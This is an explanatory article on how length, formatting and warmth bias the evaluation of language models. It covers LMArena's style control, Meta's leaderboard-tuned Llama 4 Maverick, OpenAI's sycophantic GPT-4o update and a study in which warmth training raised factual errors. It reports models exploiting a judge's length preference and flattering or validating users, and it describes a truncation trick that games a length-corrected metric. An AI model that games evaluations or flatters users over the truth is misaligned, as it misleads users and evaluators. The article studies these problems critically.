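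The same GPT-4 version, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF. One of them, whose answers averaged 2,521 characters compared with the baseline's 2,049, dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. The corrected ranking also agreed better with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

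Correcting for length can create a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the bad results to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ, so that the model term accounts for poor results first, reduced it to 12.2%.

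### Style control on LMArena

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, ranks models by people's votes. Its ordinary ranking fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that ran the site added style to the same regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + sum of (γ × style gap))

Each β is a model's strength. The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. Each feature has one coefficient γ, which all models share. The gap for a feature is (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value), rescaled so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the same difference count for more between short answers. Before rescaling, a difference of 20 tokens gives 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

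Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

For example, suppose model A writes 300 tokens and model B writes 100. The length gap, measured as the difference divided by the total, is 200 / 400 = 0.5. If the standard deviation of such gaps is 0.25, A's answer is two standard deviations longer. With a length coefficient of 0.249, this adds 2 × 0.249 = 0.50 to A's score. Suppose B is stronger by 0.3 in every other respect combined. A's net advantage is then 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, so A wins 55% of votes and ranks higher without style control. With the length term removed, A's predicted share falls to 43%, and B ranks higher.

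Like corrections to a reward model, the regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If 0.3 of A's 0.50 came from facts that voters wanted, the two models are equally good, and the corrected ranking wrongly puts B ahead. LMSYS acknowledges this limit.

The table shows how some ranks changed in August 2024, both overall and on a set of harder prompts.

| Model | Overall | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
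| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

Both small models fell in the rankings. Although formatting had smaller coefficients than length, it could matter more for a particular model. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th overall when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone.

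Arena still uses style control, but not everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it switched its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores because style affected votes differently there than in chat. The entry implies that style control was already the default for chat. Arena was still publishing a style-controlled text dataset in 2026, when andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing from it.

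In May 2026 Arena used the same technique for two other biases, adding a term for each to the regression. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favored both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

Some of Arena's newer leaderboards rely less on votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting file or express disapproval. These signals also need correcting. One score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

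### Whether to correct for style at all

A serious objection to holding length and style fixed is that style is part of what people want. If voters prefer longer or more formatted answers, a model that writes them is better for those voters, and a ranking at equal length describes a choice nobody faces. LMSYS agrees that presentation matters, and offers the corrected ranking so that readers can see style and substance separately.

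Zhang and colleagues reply that even a genuine preference for formatting causes trouble once a model trains on it, because formatting is easier to change than content. The same reasoning applies to a leaderboard that companies try to climb.

Someone choosing a chatbot for people who resemble Arena's voters can reasonably use the uncorrected ranking, but a developer who wants to know whether a new version gives better information should give more weight to the corrected one. Neither ranking measures whether the answers are true, and either can mislead when a model has changed in ways the regression doesn't include.

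### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that had not been released to the public reached second place on LMArena. Meta's launch announcement mentioned only an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed its rules. The public version later entered the ranking in 32nd place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

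Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how the two versions differed. Their method gives a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which answer shows more of a trait. It then calculates

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the language model picked one answer rather than calling a tie. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance. Their implementation sets chance agreement at 50%, so κ is 2p − 1, where p is the share of untied pairs in which the model picked the version under study. Strength is then the share of all pairs in which that version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the other did.

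| Trait | Strength in the LMArena version, compared with the public one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user more | 0.92 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The LMArena version was therefore more verbose in at least 97% of pairs and more complimentary in at least 92%. In ordinary arena data, the traits most closely associated with winning were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness as rated by the language model (0.11). These figures are much smaller because no single trait decides most votes, but Meta's tuning had moved the model a long way toward traits that voters tend to reward.

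Meta wanted a model that people would prefer to talk to, and the length, bold text and enthusiasm of its answers all increased. The uncorrected ranking didn't show this, but controlling for style showed part of it, moving the model from second place to fifth, as The Decoder reported. Comparing the model with the public version showed much more, but required access to both.

The drop to fifth leaves most of the gap between second and 32nd unexplained. Some of the gap may reflect real quality, since the tuned version could have given better answers as well as livelier ones. Neither votes nor trait comparisons show whether it did. But the original style control had no term for enthusiasm or compliments. When Arena added each answer's tone and number of emojis to the regression, the tuned Maverick was among the models that fell noticeably. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.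 Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

Willison quotes a later interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version for the top of the ranking. Zuckerberg also said that the released version had no such tuning.

### The GPT-4o update

Later the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's personality feel "more intuitive and effective." Instead, the model became overly supportive in a way OpenAI called disingenuous. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

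OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller explanation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

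Suppose a model is trained on a weighted sum of two rewards, and flattery lowers the main reward by one point but raises the user-feedback reward by two. If feedback has a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, flattery changes the total by 2w − (1 − w), so it raises the total when w exceeds one third. A developer who adds a useful signal can therefore end up rewarding flattery without changing the main reward.

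The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behavior. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched. It completed the release on April 25, saw by April 27 that the behavior was wrong, and began restoring the old version the next day.

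The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data as the new reward. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both. The testers' impressions were the only warning before launch that didn't depend on user approval.

This is strong evidence that ordinary checks can miss sycophancy, because OpenAI had a strong incentive to make its checks look better. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data. We therefore don't know how much that data contributed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

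### Training models to be warm

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of one attribute from the other changes in a model update. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this for warmth, which many companies want in an assistant. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly. They then trained five models, ranging in size from eight billion parameters to GPT-4o, to write in that style.

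The rewriting instructions were meant to keep everything else fixed. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes them in full. GPT-4o could add empathy, reassurance, informal language and words such as "we", but it had to preserve every fact, add little length, and use no emojis or new formatting.

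The trained models sounded warmer to human raters and scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, which compares how likely a text is after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". Their error rates also rose on all four sets of factual questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The average increase depended on what else the user wrote.

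| User's message | Additional errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question, with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| Question, with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question, with a false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| Question, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The study's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than these averages. Even seven points is a large change, though, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack call it a hoax, while a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

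Several controls support the conclusion that warmth was responsible:

- **General ability.** Scores on MMLU and on grade-school math barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Safety training.** Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, and shorter answers had slightly more errors. Adjusting for this reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
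- **Training in the opposite style.** The researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses. Depending on the model and the question, error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
- **Instructions instead of training.** Telling the original models to be warm also raised errors in some conditions, though less consistently.

The cold models are the most convincing control. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers made their training data by stripping the warmth from the warm rewrites. If GPT-4o had introduced factual errors when it added warmth, the cold data should have contained many of the same errors, yet the cold models didn't get consistently worse. The cold instructions also asked for concise, direct answers, so the two styles differ in more than warmth, and the study doesn't show which part of the warm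 style made the models worse.

The attribute here was warmth, and the markers that increased were reassurance and validation. MMLU, the math test and the safety test did not show the loss of accuracy. It appeared when models answered factual questions in their own words, as it also did in the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

The experiment used no reward model, so this isn't reward hacking. The models learned from examples that were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they want to seem kind, and that models pick up both habits from human writing. Preference training could strengthen the link if raters reward warmth over correctness. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as those of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together,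 but they didn't test either. Companies with more elaborate training may already avoid some of the problem. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare.

### Traits that nobody thought to measure

Some markers are harder to anticipate than length, flattery and warmth. Findeis and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which flawed personality training led OpenAI's models to talk about goblins far too often. Nobody would have thought to put this on a checklist, and a regression with terms for length and formatting would have missed it too.

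Their toolkit can also search for such traits without a preset list. A language model compares pairs of answers and proposes ways they differ, and the toolkit then measures each proposed trait across the whole dataset. Developers could add this to their usual tests with little effort, running it on answers from the old and new versions of a model before release. A person still has to decide whether a difference is an improvement.
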